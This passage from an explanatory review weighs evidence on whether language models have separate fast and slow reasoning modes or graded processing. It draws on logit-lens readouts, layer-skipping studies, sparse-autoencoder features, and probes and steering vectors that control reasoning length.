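By the fourth appearance, the margin had grown by between 5.04 and 6.89 in every base model, and the number of intervening words made no reliable difference. Most instruction-tuned models gained less, and in five of the eight the gain reliably shrank as more words intervened. In two of them, repetition reduced the margin. Forty people did a matching task, and their results fell between those of the two kinds of model. Their average response time dropped from 648 to 539 milliseconds, and the benefit faded with more intervening words but never reversed. A second experiment, in which models and people filled gaps in sentences, showed a similar pattern.

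Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically, that instruction-tuned models process them in a controlled way, and that the two modes are qualitatively distinct. But when they replaced the earlier answers in the prompt with dots, the base models kept only about 15% of the gain from repetition, so much of the "automatic" benefit may simply have come from copying the label that followed the word last time.

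Further training seems to change how models use the components involved. Disabling the ten attention heads most closely associated with priming cut the gain from 6.89 to 2.62 in the base version of Llama 3, but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned version (2.05 to 1.97). Disabling random heads in the base version reduced the gain only to 6.12.

But base and instruction-tuned models have different weights, so a difference between them can't show that either contains two systems. The shift from benefit to harm also looks gradual in the Qwen 2.5 family, where the researchers could track it across four sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (weights). The gain in the instruction-tuned models fell steadily with size and became negative only in the largest.

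### From quick to deliberate by degrees

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) make the most direct behavioural argument for the graded account in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*. They assembled 2,000 questions about everyday judgements, each with one answer that followed a mental shortcut and one that was more analytical. One question is whether a particular diet works. The shortcut answer is based on the celebrities who follow it, and the analytical answer on whether there is scientific evidence for it. Both kinds of answer averaged just over 80 tokens, so "fast" here describes a style of answer rather than the absence of written text.

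The researchers then trained versions of two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to prefer either quick or deliberate answers. The training questions contained no arithmetic exercises, but arithmetic scores changed. On one set of simple word problems, the deliberate version of Llama scored 94.4%, the original model 90.7%, and the quick version 77.2%. On a test of commonsense questions, the quick version did better, scoring 68.2% to the deliberate version's 60.9%. These were among the largest gaps, and on several other tests the two versions were within a few points.

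Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven intermediate versions of Llama, varying the share of training questions for which the deliberate answer was preferred from 12.5% to 87.5% in steps of 12.5 percentage points. As this share rose, accuracy rose smoothly on arithmetic and symbolic problems and fell smoothly on commonsense questions (r² > 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

Both a system with no internal boundary and one with two separate circuits would produce a curve like this. If the mixed training changed only how often a model used its slow circuit, a model that used it for half the word problems would score halfway between 77.2% and 94.4%, or 85.8%. One that used it for a quarter of them would score 81.5%. The nine models' scores would fall on a straight line, even though each answer came from one circuit or the other. The curve may be smooth only because the mixtures in the training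 data were evenly spaced.

Individual answers from a half-and-half model would provide some evidence but wouldn't settle the question. If the model switches between circuits, some of its answers should look fully quick and others fully deliberate. If its processing is graded, most answers should fall in between, for instance in how often they use hedging words such as "might". But separate circuits could blend their outputs, and a graded system could switch abruptly from one kind of answer to the other. Any pattern in the answers could therefore fit either account, given a suitable assumption about how internal processing turns into text.

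### Subtracting fast accuracy from slow accuracy

One response is to assume a two-part structure and use behaviour to measure the parts. Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, divide a model's performance into knowledge retrieval and reasoning adjustment. They ask each question with a prompt for an immediate answer and with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and define

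knowledge = accuracy of immediate answers,

reasoning = accuracy after reasoning − accuracy of immediate answers.

The change in accuracy from reasoning equals the share of questions that reasoning corrects minus the share that it spoils. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the smallest Qwen model tested got 53.9% right when it answered immediately and 50.0% after reasoning. Out of every 1,000 questions, reasoning corrected 138 wrong answers and spoiled 177 right ones. It spoiled far fewer in larger models. Across 15 models, reasoning raised accuracy in mathematics by 19.0 percentage points on average and lowered it in political science by 3.0. Reasoning is therefore not just more of a process that helps in every subject.

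Calling the results of this subtraction "knowledge" and "reasoning" requires two assumptions. The first is that an immediate answer involves only retrieval. But a model can compute intermediate results within a forward pass, and if it does the first half of a calculation that way, that half is counted as knowledge. The second assumption, which psychologists call pure insertion, is that slow thinking adds a stage to fast thinking without changing it. But a model told to reason might never form the immediate answer, or its own text might lead it to retrieve different facts. In that case, the difference in accuracy is still real, but it doesn't measure the contribution of a separate reasoning component.

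Guessing also affects the figures. Reasoning corrected 29.4% of the smallest Llama model's wrong answers, but choosing at random among four options would have corrected about 25%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are simplified and may not capture the underlying mechanisms.

They also compared each layer's activity under the two prompts in two of the models. Activity was similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones. They conclude that the models retrieve knowledge mainly in the lower layers and reason mainly in the higher ones. But the higher layers prepare the next token, so their activity should differ between a model about to write "B" and one about to begin an explanation, whether or not the model has separate fast and slow circuits.

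### A first guess that prolongs the reasoning

If a model forms a quick guess before it reasons, the guess might affect its reasoning. Dang, Li and colleagues tested this in *The First Impression Problem* (2025), using DeepSeek-R1 and two other models trained to reason at length. To find a model's first guess, they closed its reasoning section before it had written any real reasoning and made it answer, 64 times per question. Then they let it reason normally and measured how far the guesses were from its final answer. For example, when asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 tended to guess 2. When it reasoned, it reached the correct answer, 3, but then kept checking it.

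On each of three sets of problems, the models wrote between 21% and 43% more on questions where the guesses were further from the final answer than on questions where they were closer. The models took about equally long to reach their first answer in both groups, and the extra text came afterwards. This makes it less likely that the difference arose because harder questions cause both worse guesses and longer reasoning.

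Two further experiments tested for cause and effect in a 14-billion-parameter model. In one, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached an answer. This shortened the remaining reasoning by 31% to 54%, with little loss of accuracy on easy problems and some gain on hard ones. However, deleting the question also leaves the model with less to check its answer against, which weakens this evidence.

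The other experiment changed the model's first guesses by training it on statements about letter counts. After training on false statements about counts it had guessed well, its reasoning on those questions averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on false statements about other words. Training on true statements about counts it had guessed badly reduced the average from 601 tokens to 412. This is good evidence that a wrong first guess lengthens the reasoning, at least in letter counting.

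The result resembles a conflict between two systems, with an intuition that persists after deliberation has contradicted it. The reuse account explains the result about as well. The model's attention to the question rises to more than four times its usual level when it starts to express doubt about an answer, so the mechanism that produced the guess could be running again on the same input. Dang and colleagues also found that a probe could recover information about the guess from the activations at the question's tokens. Later text can't alter those activations, so the information is there whether or not the model goes on to reason. Recovering it doesn't show that the model uses it, and the same is true of the quotient that Darade and Thorat could read from their small networks.

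## Reading the answer layer by layer

Dang and colleagues studied first guesses that a model later reconsiders in writing. A model could also revise a first guess within a single forward pass. When completing "The capital of Illinois is", for example, it might favour Chicago in its middle layers and Springfield by the end. "Fast" here means reaching an answer by a short route through the earlier layers, and "slow" means reaching it through later layers that build on earlier results.

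### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A model normally converts only its last layer's vector into scores for tokens. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist published on LessWrong in 2020, applies the same conversion to earlier layers:

1. Run the model on a prompt and save the vector at the last token after every layer.
2. Pick a layer and rescale its vector with the normalisation step that the model uses after its last layer.
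3. Multiply the result by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using a function called softmax.

If h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ and W is the output matrix, the readout is

p(ℓ) = softmax(W · Norm(h(ℓ))).

The answer read at the last layer is the model's actual output. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that an answer read at an earlier layer is what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing.

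Earlier layers may hold information in a form that the output matrix can't decode. For example, Belrose and colleagues reported in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. They proposed the tuned lens, which multiplies a layer's vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector before converting it to a prediction. Each layer has its own matrix and constant vector, trained to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final output. The resulting predictions are more accurate than the logit lens's and closer to the final output.

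A lens trained to match the final output may do some of the later layers' computation itself, and so show an answer before the model has computed it. This makes it less suitable for checking whether a tempting answer comes first. Curth and colleagues used the logit lens for this reason. They wanted to know how close each layer was to a state from which the answer could be read directly, not what the vector would become after further processing. As with a probe, finding a readable answer at one layer doesn't show that later layers use it.

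### Measuring a change of mind

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, made the most direct search for a tempting answer that later layers override. At each layer, they compared the logit lens's probabilities for the correct answer and one wrong answer (or for the first token of each, if the answers were longer):

Δ(ℓ) = log p(correct) − log p(wrong).

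This is the margin that Ren and Wang measured at the output, also called the log-odds, and it is positive when the layer favours the correct answer. They then reduced the whole sequence of layers, from 1 to L, to two numbers. Let m be the lowest value of Δ at any layer. Then

change of mind = 0 if m ≥ 0, and otherwise min(0, Δ(L)) − m,

time to decision = the earliest layer from which Δ stays at or above 0 until the end, or L if there is none.

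(The paper's formula for time to decision takes the latest such layer. That would give L for every question the model gets right, so it is presumably a slip.)

The values below are invented, for three imaginary models with eight layers each. A positive value favours Springfield and a negative one favours Chicago.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Change of mind | Time to decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
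| Reverses | −0.1 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −2.5 | −1.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Stays wrong | −0.1 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −2.5 | −2.3 | −1.9 | −1.4 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Right throughout | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0 | 1 |

In the model that reverses, Chicago is about 12 times as probable as Springfield at layer 4 (e^2.5 ≈ 12), and Springfield is about 11 times as probable as Chicago at the end. The model that wrongly answers Chicago still gets a change-of-mind score of 1.5, because the measure counts any drop from the strongest preference for the wrong answer, whether or not the model ends up with the right one. So a high average score doesn't prove that models first favoured the tempting answer and then corrected it.

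### Results from 18 models

Hu and colleagues tested 18 base language models with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters, taking three sizes from each of six families (GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Falcon 3). The wrong answer was one that people find tempting in the competitor condition but not in the no-competitor condition, which used answers such as Marseille for the capital of France.

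| Task | Example with a competitor | Correct | Tempting | Items with / without competitor | More change of mind with a competitor? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals, recall | The capital of Illinois | Springfield | Chicago | 42 / 20 | Yes |
| Capitals, both options in the prompt | The capital of Illinois | Springfield | Chicago | 42 / 20 | Yes |
| Animals | A whale is a type of … | mammal | fish | 6 / 13 | Yes |
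| Gender | A carpenter who is somebody's grandmother | woman | man | 40 / 40 | No |
| Syllogisms | A valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion | valid | invalid | 48 / 144 | No |

Models generally decided later when there was a competing answer, including on the gender and syllogism tasks. But change of mind did not follow the expected pattern on those two tasks, which depend most on reasoning from the prompt. This weakens the case for a dual-process reading, since belief bias in syllogisms is among the main evidence for two types of thinking in people.

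When models had to recall a state's capital despite a tempting competitor, such as Chicago for Illinois, OLMo 2 13B favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the correct one in later layers. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, and Llama 3.1 405B favoured the correct one throughout. Mid-size models generally had the highest change-of-mind scores, but their scores were high with or without a competitor, so part of the score is unrelated to temptation. The largest models settled on an answer earlier, and a competitor delayed them less. If overriding a first impression took a separate system that only capable models have, one would expect the largest models to show this switch too. They may instead recall the capitals well enough that the tempting city is never favoured.

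Hu and colleagues also compared the models with people. They recorded the keystrokes of 56 people typing the names of capitals, and used other researchers' recordings of mouse movements from people sorting animals into categories. Measures of how the readout changed across layers often improved predictions of human accuracy, response time and hesitation over using the final output alone, though many combinations of measure and task explained almost nothing. In the models that had a tuned lens, it predicted the human data about as well as the logit lens did. This checks the predictions but doesn't directly test whether the early preference for Chicago also appears with the tuned lens. The abstract of the version presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, reports the same main findings.

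### Common words come first

An early preference for Chicago may reflect how common the word is more than anything about Illinois. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), early layers have little information from the prompt and promote tokens that are frequent in text as statistical guesses, most of which later layers replace with words that fit the context. Chicago is a much more common word than Springfield, so a model could favour it at layer 10 after almost any prompt about an American city.

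The choice of questions makes it hard to exclude a bias towards frequent words. In the competitor condition, the wrong answer was always the most populous city, which usually has the most common name. Without a competitor, the common name tends to be the right answer, as with Paris. A bias towards frequent words would raise change of mind when there is a competitor and lower it when there isn't, which is what Hu and colleagues found. The same could be true of "fish" and "mammal".

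The gender and syllogism tasks use the same pair of answers in both conditions ("man" and "woman", or "valid" and "invalid"), so a bias towards one word is much less likely to look like temptation. The change-of-mind pattern disappeared on these tasks, which suggests that word bias may have caused it elsewhere. But the tasks differ in other ways too, and the later decisions on them still need an explanation. A better test would pair Springfield with a tempting city whose name is no more common, or subtract the model's preference after a neutral prompt such as "The name of the city is".

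The log-odds also doesn't show how unlikely both answers may be. If an early layer gives Chicago a probability of 0.00003 and Springfield 0.00001, Chicago is three times as probable, but the layer's top choice is some other word. Curth and colleagues found that answers to their questions about family relations became readable only about two-thirds of the way through the models, so a preference between two answers before that point may mean little.

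### Earlier layers and faster reading measures

The order of layers also corresponds loosely to the timing of human reading. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) calculated the surprisal of each word in a text, −log p(word | preceding words), at every layer of 21 models. They then measured how much these values improved predictions of people's reading data, beyond what word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the two preceding words could already predict.

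Fast measures of reading include self-paced reading, in which people press a button to see each new word, and gaze duration, which is how long the eyes first rest on a word (about 200 milliseconds). Slower measures include the N400, a change in brain activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and the Maze task, in which people choose which of two words continues a sentence. The table shows how much surprisal, computed with the logit lens at five depths, improves predictions of the reading data. Higher is better, and only figures in the same row are comparable.

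| Text and human measure | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.59 | 23.75 | 21.16 | 13.37 | 7.11 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.63 | 4.26 | 8.22 | 18.19 | 31.81 |
| UCL corpus, gaze duration | 22.62 | 26.24 | 25.12 | 15.55 | 5.02 |
| UCL corpus, N400 | 57.45 | 33.30 | 14.01 | 12.89 | 32.26 |
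| Filler sentences, self-paced reading | 7.37 | 12.11 | 15.31 | 15.82 | 15.75 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the pattern, because they come from the same text. The last two are exceptions. The UCL N400 data fit the earliest layers best under the logit lens, but the order reverses under the tuned lens (11.31 in the first fifth and 37.11 in the last), so the result can depend on the choice of lens.

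Even where the pattern holds, it gives little support to the idea of two separate systems. The Natural Stories figures change steadily with depth and show no obvious boundary, although dividing the layers into only five bands could hide one. Later layers may match the Maze data because the Maze task, choosing a plausible next word, is close to what the last layer's output is for, rather than because both are slow.

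### Whether harder questions use more layers

If slow processing within a pass means building on earlier results, harder questions should draw on more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no evidence that they do. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the computations in many later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected the token the model was about to write, but had little effect on later layers or future tokens. The logit lens readout also began to converge on the final output about halfway through. They conclude that the second half mostly refines a prediction and computes few results for other layers to use.

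There is a fairly sharp boundary here, but it isn't a boundary between fast and slow answers, since every token passes through both halves.

To compare easier and harder problems, Csordás and colleagues calculated the average depth of the layers, weighting each by its influence. This average did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of hops in factual questions. (A hop is a step that depends on the one before, such as finding a singer's country and then that country's capital.) In an arithmetic example, later steps did not use later layers than earlier steps did. However, the weights came from each layer's influence on future tokens, so the average would barely reflect a late correction that affected only the current token, which is the kind at issue in the Chicago and Springfield example.

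Curth and colleagues used questions with one-token answers, which avoids averaging over a long reply. Each question was a short family story that took 2 to 10 hops to answer. For example, if Michael has a son John and John has a sister Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. In most of the smaller models, the correct answer began to emerge at the same layer regardless of the number of hops. In four of the larger ones (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B), it emerged several layers sooner for easy stories than for hard ones.

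They also replaced the vector for one word in an altered story with the corresponding vector from the original, one layer at a time, to see at which layer information about that word reached the end of the prompt. With longer chains, this transfer generally started at an earlier layer, leaving more layers for combining facts. Training GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories made their use of depth depend more clearly on difficulty, especially when the training wasn't designed to preserve their general language ability. This suggests that training partly determines how much depth a model uses.

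These results fit the graded account best, since extra hops delay the answer by some layers without activating a different part of the network. They fit the reuse account less well, because it predicts that later steps start only after earlier ones have produced their results, and Csordás and colleagues saw no such delay.

Later layers don't always improve the answer. Phi-4-Reasoning's readout was right on up to 50% of the 10-hop stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt wasn't in the right format for this model. They also cite a 2023 study by Halawi and colleagues in which misleading examples in the prompt made accuracy peak in the middle layers and then fall. Later layers in that study replaced right answers with wrong ones, so an answer that appears later isn't necessarily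 more deliberate.

### Sorting features into thirds

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a layer pattern that looks more like two systems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks a model's activations into many directions, called features, each active on few inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they picked the 2,048 features that best distinguished a prompt to be generous from one to be selfish in a game where the model divides money with a stranger.

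They then counted how often each feature was active on 90 "System 1" questions (about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions) and 90 "System 2" questions (mathematics and other multi-step problems). Each feature's score was

D = (System 2 count − System 1 count) / (System 2 count + System 1 count),

which runs from −1 to 1. After dropping features that were rarely active, they ranked the rest by D and cut the ranking into thirds. The bottom third became 327 System 1 features and the top third 328 System 2 features. The System 1 features were more common in layers 13 to 20 and the System 2 features in layers 21 to 26, out of 32.

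Cutting a ranking into thirds and comparing the top with the bottom produces two separated groups whatever the scores look like. If D were spread evenly from −1 to 1, the bottom third would average −0.67 and the top third 0.67, but the gap between them would exist only because the experimenter set the middle third aside. The labels can also be wrong about a feature's main use. If every score lay between 0.2 and 0.8, a feature with a score of 0.3 would be in the bottom third and count as System 1, though 65% of its activity was on System 2 questions. As with the selectivity of attention heads, separate circuits should show up as two clusters in the full distribution of D.

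Features with higher scores may still tend to lie deeper, but a smooth rise in D with depth would be enough to produce that pattern. The two sets of questions also differ in subject, so a feature that responds to numbers would count as System 2 even if the model used it for quick recall. In the paper's most striking result, the generous model gave away 10.3 percentage points less when the researchers gave the System 2 features the values they had under the selfish prompt. Doing the same to the System 1 features made a difference of 1.0 point, and to a random set 0.6. Depth and subject could both affect this result, because features nearer the output have fewer layers after them to dilute their effect, and the answer in this game is a number. Zhang and colleagues say that their labels describe activity on benchmarks and don't imply human-like dual processes.

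### One process or an override

A single graded process can produce a late reversal. Suppose that word frequency initially puts Springfield 2 log-odds units behind Chicago, and each of eight layers adds 0.6 in Springfield's favour as information about Illinois arrives. The log-odds after each layer would be −1.4, −0.8, −0.2, 0.4 and so on, up to 2.8. This gives a change of mind of 1.4 and a decision at layer 4, although every layer added the same amount. If Paris starts 2 units ahead of Marseille, the same process gives no change of mind.

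A curve that falls before it rises can also come from one process. The word "Illinois" might affect the last token a few layers before the word "capital" does, so that Chicago gains first. Processing sometimes shifts sharply to one reading of an ambiguous input in a model's middle layers, but a single process could produce that too if the evidence arrives abruptly. Hu and colleagues read the activations without altering them, so their results can't show whether one process overrides another or a single process accumulates evidence.

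An intervention could test whether the later layers simply add evidence or correct the tempting answer. In the imaginary model that reverses, the log-odds rises by 4.9 between layers 4 and 8, from −2.5 to 2.4. An experimenter could push the vector at layer 4 further towards Chicago, lowering the log-odds there to −4.5. If the later layers simply add their evidence, the log-odds will still rise by about 4.9, to about 0.4. If they correct the tempting answer, the rise will be larger and the final value will stay closer to 2.4. Networks often compensate for any disturbance, so the experimenter should also push towards a city that isn't a tempting answer, such as Peoria, and check that the later layers compensate less.

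To check whether such a correction was general or specific to geography, the experimenter could disable the components that contributed most to the late rise and test the model on other subjects. If a general override exists, the model should now call a whale a fish and assume a carpenter is a man, while its answers to questions with no tempting alternative stay the same. If the components only handle capitals, the model should still call a whale a mammal. If one process accumulates evidence for every answer, disabling the components should do the most damage to the answers that normally settle latest, whether or not a tempting alternative was ever ahead.

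## Probes and steering vectors for thinking speed

If a model has a slow mode, its activations should differ in that mode, and changing them in the right way should change how it reasons. Researchers use probes to look for the difference and steering vectors to test its effects. In most of these studies, the model writes some reasoning at either speed, so "fast" here means brief reasoning or none, and "slow" means long reasoning that includes expressions of doubt and checks. The model could switch between two distinct modes or vary continuously from fast to slow.

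### Training a probe and computing a steering vector

To train a probe for thinking mode, an experimenter runs the model on many questions, saves the residual stream at one layer during each response, and labels each saved vector h as fast or slow. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p(slow) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)).

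Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The experimenter then tests the probe on questions it was not trained on.

The simplest steering vector is a difference of means:

v = (average h over fast responses) − (average h over slow responses).

To steer the model, the experimenter adds αv to the residual stream h as the model writes. A positive α pushes the model towards fast responses and a negative α towards slow ones.

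Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and it can produce a similar steering vector from pairs of responses to the same question. For example, if h has only two numbers, subtracting slow from fast in four pairs might give (2.1, 0.3), (1.9, −0.4), (2.0, 0.4) and (2.0, −0.3). The consistent difference is in the first number, but the analysis starts by subtracting the average, (2.0, 0), which leaves only noise, mostly in the second number. The experimenter therefore reverses the subtraction in half of the pairs. Reversing the last two makes the first numbers 2.1, 1.9, −2.0 and −2.0. These vary far more than the second numbers, so the analysis finds the right direction.

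An accurate probe doesn't always give a good steering vector. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes and compared their weights with the direction along which the two classes differed. The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. A probe may give a dimension a large weight only because that dimension cancels noise in another.

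### Longer and shorter reasoning

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, found that a model's opening word predicts how long it will reason. On 500 maths problems, the 100 shortest responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged about 260 tokens and typically began with "To" or "First". The 100 longest averaged about 24,400 and began with "Okay" or "Alright". Across four tests, forcing the model to begin with "To" made its responses 5.4 times shorter on average, and the model kept 60% of its usual accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter version gave responses 3.3 times shorter and kept 68% of its accuracy.

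They used these two styles to build a steering vector. For each of several thousand maths questions, they sampled a fast and a slow response, and they kept the roughly 6,000 pairs in which both answers were correct. They took the first two steps of the fast response, cut the slow response to about the same length, and saved the activations at the last token of each. Without matched lengths, the vector might reflect only how far into a response the model was. They then ran principal component analysis on 4,000 of the pairs to get a direction for each layer. In the later layers, this direction separated fast from slow responses almost perfectly in the remaining pairs.

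Lin and colleagues then added the direction at every token in the later layers of four models. The table shows their average results for two of those models over four tests (two in mathematics, one in science and one in programming).

| Strength α | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: accuracy | Tokens | QwQ-32B: accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −6 (slowest) | 75.6% | 9,504 | 82.4% | 9,514 |
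| −4 | 76.2% | 8,608 | 82.5% | 9,131 |
| −2 | 74.1% | 7,390 | 82.2% | 8,541 |
| 0 (no steering) | 74.2% | 6,504 | 81.5% | 8,273 |
| 4 | 71.0% | 4,824 | 81.3% | 7,395 |
| 8 | 67.6% | 3,424 | 80.3% | 6,978 |
| 12 | 58.7% | 2,249 | 79.8% | 6,563 |
| 16 (fastest) | 49.3% | 1,185 | 78.1% | 6,310 |

Response length fell at every step from the slowest setting to the fastest, as expected of a single graded system. Accuracy stopped improving while responses were still getting longer. The average gain across all four models was 1.46 percentage points at −4 and 1.17 at −6. Some models responded to steering much more strongly than others. The strongest steering towards fast responses cut the first model's token count by about four-fifths but QwQ's by less than a quarter.

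The direction affects more than response length. When Lin and colleagues stopped the unsteered models at the length of the steered responses and asked for an answer, accuracy was 8 to 11 points lower than with steering. Making the 7-billion-parameter model continue by adding the word "Wait" three times added about 5,300 tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while steering it at −4 added about 1,600 tokens and raised accuracy by 1.7 points.

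The direction may still partly encode tone. In the paper's example pair, the fast response opens formally ("To determine the greatest integer x") and the slow one chattily ("Okay, so I have this problem here"). Lin and colleagues also tried a direction computed from the first token alone, which can reflect little besides the choice of opening word. On science questions at a strength of 8, this direction shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses by about 1,300 tokens, roughly half the 2,500-token reduction from the standard direction.

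In another experiment, Lin and colleagues varied the model's speed within a single response. They estimated each token's difficulty from how much the logit lens readout at earlier layers differed from the final output. They slowed the model when this estimate jumped and gradually sped it up otherwise. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on average and token use fell by 8.6%. Whatever the steering direction controls, a model's speed doesn't have to stay fixed for the whole response.

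ThinkEdit, a method that Sun and colleagues published in 2025, edits the weights instead of the activations. According to vauban's *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a research brief for an interpretability software project, the method starts by comparing activations from responses of over 1,000 tokens with those from responses of under 100. It then finds the 4% of attention heads that push most strongly towards short reasoning. If v is the direction of that push, scaled to length 1, the edit replaces each of these heads' output weights W with

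W(I − vvᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. The heads can then write nothing along v, but the rest of their output stays the same. The edit changes about 0.2% of the model's parameters and raised accuracy by 6.39% on cases where the model had reasoned only briefly.

The edit shows that a few heads have a large influence on the length of reasoning, which is compatible with any of the four accounts. Its small size doesn't establish that short reasoning has a separate circuit, because the 4% is a cut-off on a ranking, like the thirds into which Zhang and colleagues divided their features. The heads below the cut-off may have the same effect, only slightly weaker. The edited heads may also do other work, since the edit leaves most of their output unchanged.

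### Several habits or one slow mode

Slow reasoning includes several habits, and a model might have one without the others. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, compared five models trained to reason at length with five ordinary ones. The reasoning models wrote about twice as many sentences (27.6 versus 14.4) and spent a larger share of them on backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. Both groups spent a similar share on straightforward deduction. This fits the reuse account fairly well, because deduction, the basic step, appears in both groups' responses and the reasoning models add ways of checking and redirecting it.

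The researchers had GPT-4o label the sentences in 500 reasoning chains, and computed a direction for each habit:

v(habit) = (average activation during the habit) − (average activation over all the chains).

In tests on 50 new tasks, adding the direction for backtracking made three smaller reasoning models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The directions for uncertainty, example testing and bringing in outside knowledge worked the same way. Most of the directions were distinct from one another.

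These results show that an experimenter can separately adjust parts of what looks like one slow mode. They are weaker evidence that no general slow mode exists. All of the chains are slow reasoning, so anything they share appears in both averages and cancels out when the formula's second term is subtracted. If a model had a general slow mode plus specific settings for backtracking and doubt, this method would detect the specific settings and miss the mode. Lin and colleagues' comparison of fast and slow responses has the opposite weakness, since it combines every difference between the two styles into a single direction.

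### An abrupt change where reasoning ends

Reasoning models end their reasoning with a special token and then write the answer. A case study of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B compared activations before and after this token. The direction given by the difference between the two mean activations separated reasoning tokens from answer tokens in nearly every layer, with a clear gap from about the fifth of the 32 layers onwards. Scores along this direction changed sign abruptly at the special token.

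This looks more like a switch than anything in Lin and colleagues' results, but even a graded system could change suddenly at the marker, because every later token can attend to it. Differences in vocabulary explain little of the gap, since correcting for which tokens appear in each part left the direction almost unchanged (cosine similarity 0.88). The direction was also similar (0.86) when the answers came from runs in which the model skipped its reasoning, so it doesn't depend on the answer coming late in a long response.

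Attempts to find a switch between answering and reasoning failed. Steering one layer closed at most about 40% of the gap in probability when pushing from answering to reasoning, and about 10% in the other direction. Steering several layers at once appeared more reliable, but the evidence was only an informal reading of the outputs. On short maths prompts, one attention head in an early layer seemed to control almost the whole change, as a switch would, but this pattern disappeared on longer prompts.

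The direction also depended on the subject. Directions from different mathematical tests closely resembled one another, as did those from philosophy and history, but the two groups were not well aligned. A general reasoning mode should look similar across subjects. Still, all the directions overlapped somewhat, with cosine similarities above 0.32, so the model may combine a shared signal with subject-specific ones.

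### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

A language model's answer might be determined before it writes any reasoning. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) tested this by training linear probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, taken at the last token of the prompt in layer 18 of 32. The probes had to predict which answer the model would choose after writing an explanation. For example, when asked whether osteoclasts deposit or resorb bone, the model explained that they break bone down and then chose the second option. The probe's task was to predict that choice before the model began its explanation.

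The probes beat chance on all eight multiple-choice datasets. Their accuracy was 88% on ARC, a set of school science questions, but poor on MedMCQA (medicine), PiQA (physical common sense) and MMLU. Ashok and May therefore used only the probes' high-confidence predictions, with a threshold set for 90% accuracy. These covered 37% of the questions on average.

Skipping the explanation whenever a probe was confident reduced computation by an average of 65% across 27 datasets, including tests of sentiment and fact checking, but by as little as 4.7% on one dataset. It never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 points. The probes did worse when the model went on to write longer explanations, and their predictions of whether its answer would be wrong were close to chance.

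The probes also tended to be right on the questions that the model got right, probably because the model could have answered many of those questions immediately. Its immediate and reasoned answers would then agree, and the probe would only have to detect the immediate one. If so, written reasoning matters little on easy questions and more on hard ones, which is consistent with all of the accounts.

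A probe can read information that the model may not use, such as the quotient in the small arithmetic networks that Darade and Thorat trained. They also probed networks with random weights, before any training, and could already read the intermediate results to a substantial degree, in some cases almost as well as after training. The untrained networks couldn't do the task, so the probe was finding a quantity that could be recovered from the jumbled input. When they searched the trained networks for a small set of connections that could do most of the task, they found mostly separate routes for the number, the base and the digit position, which came together only near the output.

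Anyone who trains a probe for thinking mode should therefore both run it on an untrained copy of the model and replace the activations it reads with those from another run.

### Moving activations from written reasoning into a direct answer

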